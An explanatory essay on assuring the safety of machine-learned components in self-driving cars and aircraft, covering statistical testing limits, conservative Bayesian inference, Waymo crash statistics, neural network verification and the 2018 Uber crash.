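Simon Burton of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy thinks safety assurance has to change. In a talk announced by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, he describes a shift from deterministic safety engineering to assurance under uncertainty. Roughly speaking, conventional engineers try to list the conditions a system will face and show that it responds correctly to each. AI-based autonomous systems operate in an open world, so they will face some conditions that nobody has listed.

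In their paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton and colleagues identify the underlying causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments and choose extensions to conventional methods based on those causes. They want to combine these extensions in a single framework.

Burton's approach makes the uncertainty part of the argument, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby look for assurance outside the learned component. For the pedestrian detector, engineers could state in such a safety case how sure they are that they have identified all the relevant lighting conditions and, separately, that the test images represent real streets. An assessor could then see where more work would help most.

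Conditions that nobody has thought of are hard to quantify, but even small doubts matter. In the previous section's worst-case calculation for an emergency brake, a doubt of 1 per cent outweighed everything the engineers knew about the brake.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

In their main objection to the trustworthiness perspective, Bloomfield and Rushby use a distinction from Winther and Fredriksen's conference paper *Safe AI vs safe use of AI* (2025). "Safe AI" means making the AI itself behave well, and "safe use of AI" means engineering the whole system to remain safe even if the AI behaves badly. For example, training the pedestrian detector on more images of people in the rain contributes to safe AI, while driving more slowly in the rain or adding a radar-based emergency brake contributes to safe use.

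Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers rely more on safe AI as learned components take over more of a system. They consider improvements to the model "welcome and necessary" but not enough. If developers retrain a detector because it fails in bright sunlight, it will probably fail less often there, but they will not know how many other conditions make it fail, so nobody can say how often it will fail overall. Bloomfield and Rushby write that language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects", and the same could well be true of networks that interpret street scenes.

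They also want engineers to start with the system's purpose, identify the harms it could do, and derive the required level of assurance from those harms. Work on trustworthiness often starts from general properties of the AI instead. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature and groups these properties into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", which includes transparency. Improving some of these properties may not reduce harm. For example, a pedestrian detector could become more usable and transparent but still miss as many pedestrians.

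This second criticism is unfair to AMLAS, which starts from the car's hazards and requires criteria for acceptable risk. AMLAS includes properties such as interpretability only if they affect safety. Several of its authors also contributed to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which covers the whole system. The criticism fits the taxiing network better, because it had no accuracy requirement, and also NASA's list, which sets no required level of assurance.

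The first criticism applies to all of them. AMLAS's accuracy of 0.93 is only an illustration, but it shows how much the two ways of thinking differ. If it meant that the detector missed seven of every hundred pedestrians, the failure rate would be 70 times the 10⁻³ that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance.

### The argument over partial credit

A learned component may not need to reach such a rate alone. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy from conventional components can reduce how much assurance the learned one needs. The learned component would then get credit for a small part of the risk reduction, much as in the milder reading of the labels in footnote 19.

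Suppose a car may fail to brake for at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and engineers can show that its radar-based emergency brake misses one in 1,000. The safety case fails if it counts only the radar brake. If engineers can also show that the car's machine-learning pedestrian detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100, and if the two systems fail independently, the case succeeds because both systems will miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000.

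The weak point is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. A child who steps out from behind a parked van is hard for both to detect. If the detector misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the brake also misses, the car will fail to brake for one in 10,000, which is ten times too many. Safety therefore depends on how well the detector does on the pedestrians that the brake misses, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

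Refusing all credit can also rule out useful systems, such as the retinal model and guards with learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby even call for research into AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". But nobody can demonstrate this without a justified claim about how often a learned checker fails, and the strict reading of the labels excludes such claims.

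The two sides' positions therefore seem closer than their slogans. Ordinary testing might support a small credit, such as one miss in 100, but neither AMLAS nor assurance measures have shown anything close to one in a million for a component of this kind.

### What would make a component weakly assured

To earn even a small credit, the detector's developers would first have to define a failure and connect it to a harm. For example, they could count a failure whenever the detector reports an empty road for a full second while a pedestrian is within the car's stopping distance. They would then have to state a maximum failure rate, its unit and their confidence in it.

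They would also need different test data. AMLAS's verification images deliberately include many difficult situations, which helps to find faults but makes the images poorly suited to estimating how often the detector fails in normal driving. For that estimate, the images have to reflect how often the car meets each condition, or the developers have to correct for the difference. The result would apply only to the tested version of the detector, in the conditions the images represent. Engineers would also have to know how often the car fails to detect that it has left those conditions.

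Evidence from how a component was developed can reduce an assessor's doubt about its failure rate, though it cannot supply the rate itself. A good test result is more convincing if the developers never saw the test images and can explain how they chose the training data, and less so if they tried fifty networks on the same test images and reported only the best.

Even then, a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 has ten times the 10⁻³ failure rate for weak assurance. Its developers could try to demonstrate a lower rate through much more testing, or they could add a second perception system that works differently and show that it detects at least nine in ten of the pedestrians the first one misses.

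## Unassured components and what testing can show

The simplest design for a self-driving car puts learned perception and a learned action component in a row, with no guard to check either. If perception misses a cyclist, nothing later in the chain can correct the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby show this design in the first of their eight diagrams and label both the local model and the action component unassured.

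Bloomfield and Rushby call these components unassured, though the car's developers may well call them trustworthy, because careful training does not supply a justified limit on failures. Testing might supply one, since a tester can count failures without understanding their causes. The amount of testing needed depends on the failure rate and on what the tester already knows.

### Bought-in software and limits on credit

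Engineers faced a similar problem with software they bought rather than wrote. Commercial off-the-shelf software (COTS), such as an operating system, and "software of uncertain pedigree" (SOUP) often lack the records a safety case needs. Engineers usually rely on such software as little as possible and put checks around it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the dependability perspective as very similar to the methods developed for COTS and SOUP, including car software that was not built to an ASIL.

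The comparison is slightly too favorable to learned components, because an operating system's supplier could in principle provide readable source code, while a reviewer would learn very little from a network's weights.

In process industries such as oil refining and chemicals, the standard IEC 61511 limits how much a safety case may rely on a plant's ordinary control system if that system was not built to the standard. The safety case may claim that the system reduces a risk by at most a factor of ten. It must also assume that the system's own dangerous failures happen at a rate of at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, a limit that also appears in IEC 61508. Both limits apply even if the control system has run for years without trouble.

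These rules are a useful comparison for the partial credit discussed in the previous section, although they were not written for learned components. In the radar brake example, a cap of ten on the learned detector would limit the safety case to claiming one miss in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, however well the detector performed in tests.

### Testing without failures

If failures on different demands are independent, a tester who sees none in n demands can state with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than about 3/n. A component that fails with probability p on each demand has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. In this classical sense, 95 per cent confidence means that a worse component would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

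The table applies this to three of the failure rates on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale and treats each hour of operation as one test.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free tests needed | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing alone can thus reach 10⁻³ without much trouble and 10⁻⁶ with a large fleet. It cannot reach 10⁻⁹ in any useful time.

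This problem still applies to a learned classifier, even though it doesn't have to be tested in real time. At 100 images per second, a computer could run 3 million test images in a little over eight hours, but someone has to collect 3 million images that are independent of each other, represent real use and have correct labels. Ten thousand frames of the same pedestrian aren't independent, so they are closer to one test than to ten thousand.

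Bloomfield and Rushby use a different rule to make the same point. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without a failure is about even. More generally, the chance of surviving m more hours is roughly n/(n + m). An aircraft type may need to go 10⁹ hours without a catastrophe, so even odds of achieving that would require 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. The 10⁹ hours is a third of the figure in the table because it gives only even odds, which no regulator would accept when approving an aircraft.

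### Adding prior confidence

Aircraft are certified, so engineers must get their confidence from something besides testing. They examine how a system was designed and built and become fairly sure that it has few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines that confidence with a feasible amount of testing.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, but has no idea how often any faults would cause a failure. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require a guess at this rate. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) instead uses the rate that gives the worst final answer. A high rate would probably have shown up during testing, and a very low one would do little harm later, so the worst rate lies somewhere in between. The assessor then applies Bayes' theorem. Each failure-free hour makes it slightly less likely that the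 system has faults, since a faulty system might have failed by then.

If q is the failure rate in the faulty case, the chance of 10n more hours without a failure, after n hours of successful testing, is

(0.95 + 0.05e^(−11qn)) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−qn)).

The probability of a further 10n hours without failure is lowest, at about 96 per cent, when q is about one failure per 4n hours. Without the prior confidence, the n/(n + m) rule gives only one chance in eleven. With that confidence, n hours of testing can therefore support a claim about roughly 10n hours of operation. But nearly all of the 96 per cent comes from the 95 per cent prior confidence, so an assessor who was wrong about the 95 per cent would learn little from the test.

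A self-driving car is unlikely to have no faults at all, and such cars do sometimes crash. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore extended CBI to weaker prior beliefs and to tests that include failures. Their assessor starts with confidence θ that the car's fatality rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is no higher than a less demanding figure p. In the worst case, the car either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than p. After n fatality-free miles, confidence in the claim is at least

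θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues take human drivers' rate in 2013, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, as p, and a rate one hundred times lower as ε. The number of fatality-free miles needed for 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver depends heavily on θ:

| Starting point | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical test, no prior belief | 275 million |
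| 90% confident that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

If the assessor starts with 50 per cent confidence that the car will meet the goal, the formula gives about 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical test. Prior belief reduces the driving needed only if the assessor already thinks the car will probably meet the goal. An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no driving.

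Shortening the test from 275 million miles to 69 million also makes it easier to pass. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47 per cent chance of completing the shorter distance without a fatality, compared with 5 per cent for the longer one. With the shorter test, the case depends mostly on the evidence for the 90 per cent figure.

CBI guards against overoptimism because no amount of driving can support a failure rate below ε, the lowest rate the assessor had grounds to believe in beforehand. Zhao and colleagues also warn that each question has its own worst case. An assessor who uses the worst case for the expected failure rate to calculate confidence that the rate is below a limit will overestimate that confidence.

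### Bootstrapping

Even if testing has to cover only a tenth of the required hours, an aircraft type that must go 10⁹ hours without a failure would need 10⁸ hours of testing. Bootstrapping avoids this by starting with a lower requirement. Only a few aircraft are flying in the first year, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that confidence in perhaps 10⁵ hours is enough. With strong prior confidence, that takes 10⁴ hours of testing, which ten aircraft could complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its flying hours support a prediction for a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

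*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates the same process with flights. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by then, while flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand. A thousand flights are far too few to predict the whole life of an aircraft type, but they may be enough for the first six months.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, criticises bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it as sound when it starts from justified prior confidence, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. They concede his point that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start and that successful operation then allows engineers to lower their estimate. They compare this with the British principle of keeping risk as low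 as reasonably practicable.

That defence is reasonable for aircraft, where the prior confidence comes from a mature process. It is weaker for cars, because they also put pedestrians at risk who, unlike the early passengers, have not chosen to take part. And if a developer has no justified prior, nobody knows at the start whether the first year's risk is tolerable, because the evidence is supposed to come from that year of driving.

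*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars that ties each stage of a fleet's growth to a CBI prediction over a limited "confidence horizon". This keeps exposure small while there is little evidence, but the method still needs a prior.

Failures complicate bootstrapping but do not necessarily end it. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Repairing a learned component, however, usually means retraining it, and it is hard to tell what else the retraining has changed.

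### Why a learned component rarely has the prior

Zhao and colleagues explain that an assessor should base prior confidence on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. Aviation has decades of such experience, but nobody has a comparable record for large neural networks. That record would probably be discouraging, because ordinary testing already finds mistakes in most of these networks.

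A pedestrian detector that misses people in its own test images certainly has faults, so the 95 per cent in Bloomfield and Rushby's example cannot apply to it. Even if an assessor allowed a 5 per cent chance that a detector was free of faults, the same worst-case calculation would give about a 9 per cent chance of 10n more hours without a failure, which is no better than having no prior.

The weaker prior, confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, is more promising. But Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it mainly on simple safety subsystems that engineers could verify conventionally, much like a backup guard. Their 90 per cent confidence therefore applies to a car with a guard. An unguarded design lacks that evidence, so the assessor has to rely on simulation and whatever tests and proofs exist for the network.

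With a prior of this kind, a single fatality also greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose the claim is a fatality rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, a little over a third of the human rate, and θ is again 90 per cent. The formula requires about 190 million miles if there is no fatality. Zhao and colleagues find that the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles if there is one. This twentyfold increase occurs because the worst case changes. The assessor's confidence might have been in an almost perfect car. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a single death destroys most of that confidence. A conventional Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior requires only 1.15 billion miles after one fatality, but only because it assumes things about the car that the assessor doesn't know.

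### Conditions for a valid test

All these calculations assume that the tests are valid. Bloomfield and Rushby write that meeting the conditions for validity is very demanding even at 10⁻³. Testers have to draw the tests at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in real use. Using the system haphazardly does not meet this requirement. The profile for an emergency shutdown system might consist of a few temperatures and pressures and how they change, but for a camera it covers everything that can appear in a street, including things nobody has thought of, and the rare scenes matter most.

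Developers often fill the gaps with simulated scenes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that developers first establish confidence in the simulator, including its software and its model of the vehicle. They should also justify any changes to the vehicle's behaviour needed to make it work in the simulator. Otherwise, the results of even a million simulated miles may reflect the simulator more than how the vehicle would behave on real roads.

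A test also needs an oracle, a means of deciding whether the component gave the right answer. Engineers can usually calculate the right answer for conventional software. For images, the oracle is a label from a person or, increasingly, from another AI system. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a tester trying to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million will find a thousand bad labels for every real failure. Checking each disagreement by hand removes the false alarms, but it won't reveal cases where the component and the label are wrong in the same way.

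Test evidence also depends on the component staying the same, but developers often retrain learned components, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence can carry over. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough to claim human-level safety with 95 per cent confidence given their strong prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and if 80 per cent confident, about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed because the new version no longer has the strong prior of its own, only the assessor's belief that it is at least as good as its predecessor.

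The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, because the conditions of use have to stay the same too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a move to easier conditions, where adverse situations make up 9 per cent of scenarios instead of 14 per cent. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 89.9 per cent, and further evidence from those conditions hardly helps. A move to harder conditions would presumably bring a smaller gain.

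### A reliability model for classifiers

Some researchers have tried to learn more from each test of a learned component. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that a classifier will misclassify a random input. They believe their model is the first to combine the operational profile with evidence of robustness, which is a network's ability to give the same answer when an input changes slightly.

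Their method works with small regions of the space of possible inputs, each small enough that every input in it should have the same correct label. This largely takes care of the oracle, because one reliable label covers many slightly different images. Within each region, they estimate the proportion of inputs that the network gets wrong. They then weight each proportion by how likely real use is to produce an input from that region, and add up the results:

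probability of misclassification = Σ (probability of region × proportion wrong in region).

Suppose, as an oversimplified example, that there are only two regions. Daylight accounts for 90 per cent of inputs, and the network gets one in 10,000 of them wrong. Dusk accounts for the other 10 per cent, and the network gets one in 100 wrong. The overall failure rate is 0.00109, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from dusk. If dusk's share of inputs doubled, the failure rate would nearly double without any change to the network. An error in the operational profile can therefore distort the estimated failure rate as much as an error in the tests.

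Dong and colleagues tried the method on standard datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They present it partly as a source of the prior knowledge that Zhao and colleagues' calculation needs. Zhao worked on both papers. The method fills a gap by offering a justified starting figure for the learned component itself.

It is less clear how far the figure can be trusted for a car's camera. Bloomfield and Rushby object that techniques for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to object detectors like those in self-driving cars, and that a robust network can still be inaccurate. Dong and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating the proportion of bad inputs instead of proving that none exist, and they count wrong answers as well as unstable ones. But the estimate covers only the regions around inputs that somebody has thought to collect or model, so it leaves out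 scenes unlike any of them.

The result is also a rate per input and must be converted to a rate over time before it can go into a safety case. A detector that misclassifies one image in a million and processes ten images a second makes a mistake about every 28 hours. Most of those mistakes will be harmless, but the model does not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

### Driverless mileage

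Testing on public roads avoids several of these problems, because the operational profile is real and a crash is hard to mislabel. The largest published record comes from Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last column converts Waymo's rates to hourly rates at 30 miles per hour, the average speed that Bloomfield and Rushby use. At lower speeds, the hourly rates would be lower.

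| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human rate would produce, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles. The 95 per cent upper limit on the crash rate is then about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. This is just under 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the mileage supports the figure for modest assurance, as long as the claim concerns serious crashes of the whole car on the kinds of streets where it has driven.

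The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, independently studied about 50 million of these miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the researchers first had to decide which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles, so even crash data need an oracle to determine which incidents count. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies,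 which do not have to disclose their driverless mileage.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities. If no one had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the 3/n rule would give a limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, almost exactly the human rate that Zhao and colleagues used. But *Data*, a news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, which drove off. This death counts, though few people would blame the Waymo car for it, because Waymo's comparisons and human statistics both include crashes regardless of fault. Even if this was the only death, counting it raises the limit to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, some 60 per cent above the human rate.

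Showing a fatality rate ten times lower than that of human drivers would take about 2.75 billion fatality-free miles. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles every three months. At that pace, it would need about 12 more years to reach 2.75 billion, though a growing fleet would reach it sooner. Showing a rate one hundred times lower, which Bloomfield and Rushby think the public might demand, would take 27.5 billion miles.

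Waymo's crash rates combine miles from many versions of its software, so they describe an average of past versions and do not directly apply to the one now on the road. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. According to *Data*, the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix problems around construction sites. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not the mileage, to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and treats the crash data as a check afterwards.

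The figures are also very weak evidence about any single learned component. Waymo's cars combine many sensors and can request information from a human agent in difficult situations. The crash rate could be low even if the pedestrian detector made frequent mistakes, as long as the rest of the system caught them. An engineer who moved that detector into a car without those safeguards could not cite the 271.3 million miles as evidence of its safety.

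## Why some components and systems are called unassurable

Bloomfield and Rushby call something unassurable for two separate reasons. The first is opacity, which arises when a component's behaviour comes from training and nobody can show why it behaves as it does. The second is dependence, which arises when a guard acts on a local model that nobody can vouch for, even if engineers have verified every line of the guard's code. In their diagrams, they write "unassurable" only beside guards and architectures that have the dependence problem. In their text, they also apply it to guards that use learned perception of their own, because of their opacity.

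Solving the opacity problem would require a better way to analyse networks, but giving the guard a local model that engineers can assure removes the dependence, however they build the model.

### The opacity argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A strong claim about a component's failures requires a thorough understanding of how the component works, because tests alone cannot support it.
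- Nobody can understand a large learned component that thoroughly.
- Therefore, nobody can make a strong claim about the failures of such a component.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it does not cover weaker claims. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for applications that need only modest confidence, although they add that the usual AI benchmarks do not qualify as such testing. A detector could therefore be assurable to a failure rate of one in a hundred demands but not to one in a million.

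Human drivers are only an apparent exception to the first premise. Statisticians are very sure of American drivers' fatal accident rate, even though nobody fully understands how a driver's brain recognises a pedestrian, because Americans drive over three trillion miles a year. No developer can collect that much driving data before selling a car. Human drivers also don't all change at once every few months, as cars can when their software is updated.

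A better objection is that mathematical proof, like understanding, is an alternative to testing. A strong claim needs a reason to believe that the component behaves properly in all circumstances, including untested ones. A proof can provide that reason even if nobody can explain what any single weight in the network is for.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that determines how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers originally stored the turning advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

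Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

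Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests cannot rule out a mistake between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore set out to prove properties of the networks for every input in a given range.

Each network has 300 internal nodes called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Given which nodes are passing on their numbers, a program could solve the rest with the simplex method, a standard technique for linear equations and inequalities. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property, and if the search ends without finding one, the property holds. It starts with values that may break the rules for some nodes, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only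 when it has repaired the same node several times. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

The table shows seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
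| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for 1 network | – |
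| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The two false results had different causes. The 35 networks that violated the second property tend to repeat their previous advice. Katz and colleagues report that this later proved acceptable, so the property was stricter than necessary. In the last row, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

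These results show that the second premise is too broad if it covers all learned components. However, Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would be far too slow. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the rounding errors small, but they acknowledge that the checks do not guarantee a correct answer.

### Larger networks and the missing specification

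Verification tools have improved considerably since then, and an annual competition compares them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and supports many types of network, including transformers, the type behind modern language models. The problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, as well as image classifiers.

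A typical problem for an image classifier covers only one image, such as a handwritten digit. The tool receives the image and a limit on how much each pixel may change. It must then prove that no change within the limit alters the classifier's answer, or find one that does. The tool has six hours for a whole set of problems, which is 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100.

The tools themselves are hard to check. Under the scoring rules, a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. A mistaken proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found such an input.

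Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the next contest, which again compared the tools for speed and for the size of network they can handle. One of the 2025 tools also offered a method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

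Bloomfield and Rushby raise two objections to this work that would still apply if the tools became much faster. The first is that a robust network can still be inaccurate. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one photograph, a proof of robustness around that photograph shows only that it will also miss her in all the slightly altered versions. Robustness still matters, because changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a completely different answer, and small stickers can make it misread a traffic sign.

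Their second reply is that proving selected properties of a network is often closer to static analysis than to full verification. Static analysis examines a program without running it and can show, for example, that it never divides by zero. A program may pass that check and still calculate the wrong braking distance. Similarly, an ACAS Xu network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

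This reply is stronger against robustness proofs than against the ACAS Xu work, where the properties concern the advice itself. The lookup table also defines the intended advice, so engineers could in principle compare a network with it over the whole range of inputs. That would be close to full verification, though the table could still rest on wrong assumptions about how aircraft behave.

A pedestrian detector has no such table. A two-megapixel colour camera gives it about six million inputs instead of five, which a faster tool might eventually handle. But engineers would also have to tell the tool which of the possible images contain a pedestrian, and they trained a network because they could not write that down. Bloomfield and Rushby mention work that verifies some aspects of lane detection, but point out that older methods can detect lanes without machine learning. Proof seems to work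 best where engineers could have managed without a network, which limits its use for perception.

### Interpretability and guaranteed safe AI

Interpretability research challenges the second premise more directly, by trying to find out what happens inside a network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but in June 2025 they considered it "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". They also cite work that finds significant differences between the concepts people form and those language models form.

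Their judgement could soon be outdated, so the reasons for it matter more. Suppose researchers find a group of neurons in a detector that activates when a pedestrian is in view. This would help developers find faults to fix, for instance if the group also responds to lamp posts. But to support a strong claim, the researchers would have to show that the group responds to every pedestrian in every relevant condition, and that the rest of the network always uses its signal properly. If they show this by checking more images, they are testing again. Interpretability would refute the premise only if it explained the mechanism well enough to predict the detector's behaviour on images unlike any the researchers had tried.

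A system's explanations of its own decisions are even weaker evidence. For example, a loan system may report that it would have approved an application if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Bloomfield and Rushby think such explanations may be useful because a conventional program can compare them with the lender's policy, but warn that the explanations can be manipulated.

"Guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, is more ambitious. Its supporters hope to obtain quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour from a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. If this worked for large learned components, the second premise would be false.

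In their 2024 conference paper, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps engineers take to build and assure a critical system. It has no explicit place for hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. They concede that these may be implicit. Elsewhere they call the proposal speculative.

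Safety engineers know how to add the missing steps, so the proposal is incomplete but not impossible. The model of the world is probably a bigger obstacle for perception. A proof that a car will not hit pedestrians would need a model of how people of all shapes, in all clothes and weather, produce the images that reach the camera, which is the specification problem again. The proposal looks more practical if the verifier checks each proposed action during operation instead of checking the network beforehand, but then the verifier is a guard and needs a local model.

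### A verified guard on a shared local model

In the third of Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, a conventional action guard shares its local model with the learned action component that it checks. Engineers can prove something useful about this guard. If the local model is accurate, the guard will never allow a manoeuvre that leads to a collision. But the safety case needs the claim without the "if". Roughly speaking,

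chance of a collision ≤ chance that the local model is dangerously wrong + chance that the guard fails although the local model is right.

Even if verification brings the last term down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, nobody can put a useful limit on the total without a limit on the chance that the local model is dangerously wrong.

Several published safety systems for self-driving cars have this weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field, which are meant to keep a car from creating unsafe situations, and REDriver, which checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic laws. All three focus on actions and rely on the primary system's local model. They still help with road users that the car has detected. Engineers could remove the dependence by giving the guard separate perception or its own simple sensors.

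### The Uber crash

A local model can be dangerously wrong even when the sensors have detected the object. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. The car had cameras, radars and lidar. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce this timeline of how it classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
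| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

The car combined its sensor data using a priority scheme that switched from one sensor to another, while the sensors' classifications also kept changing. As a result, the tracking system never determined where she was going. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than twice the distance it needs to stop, but only about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds.

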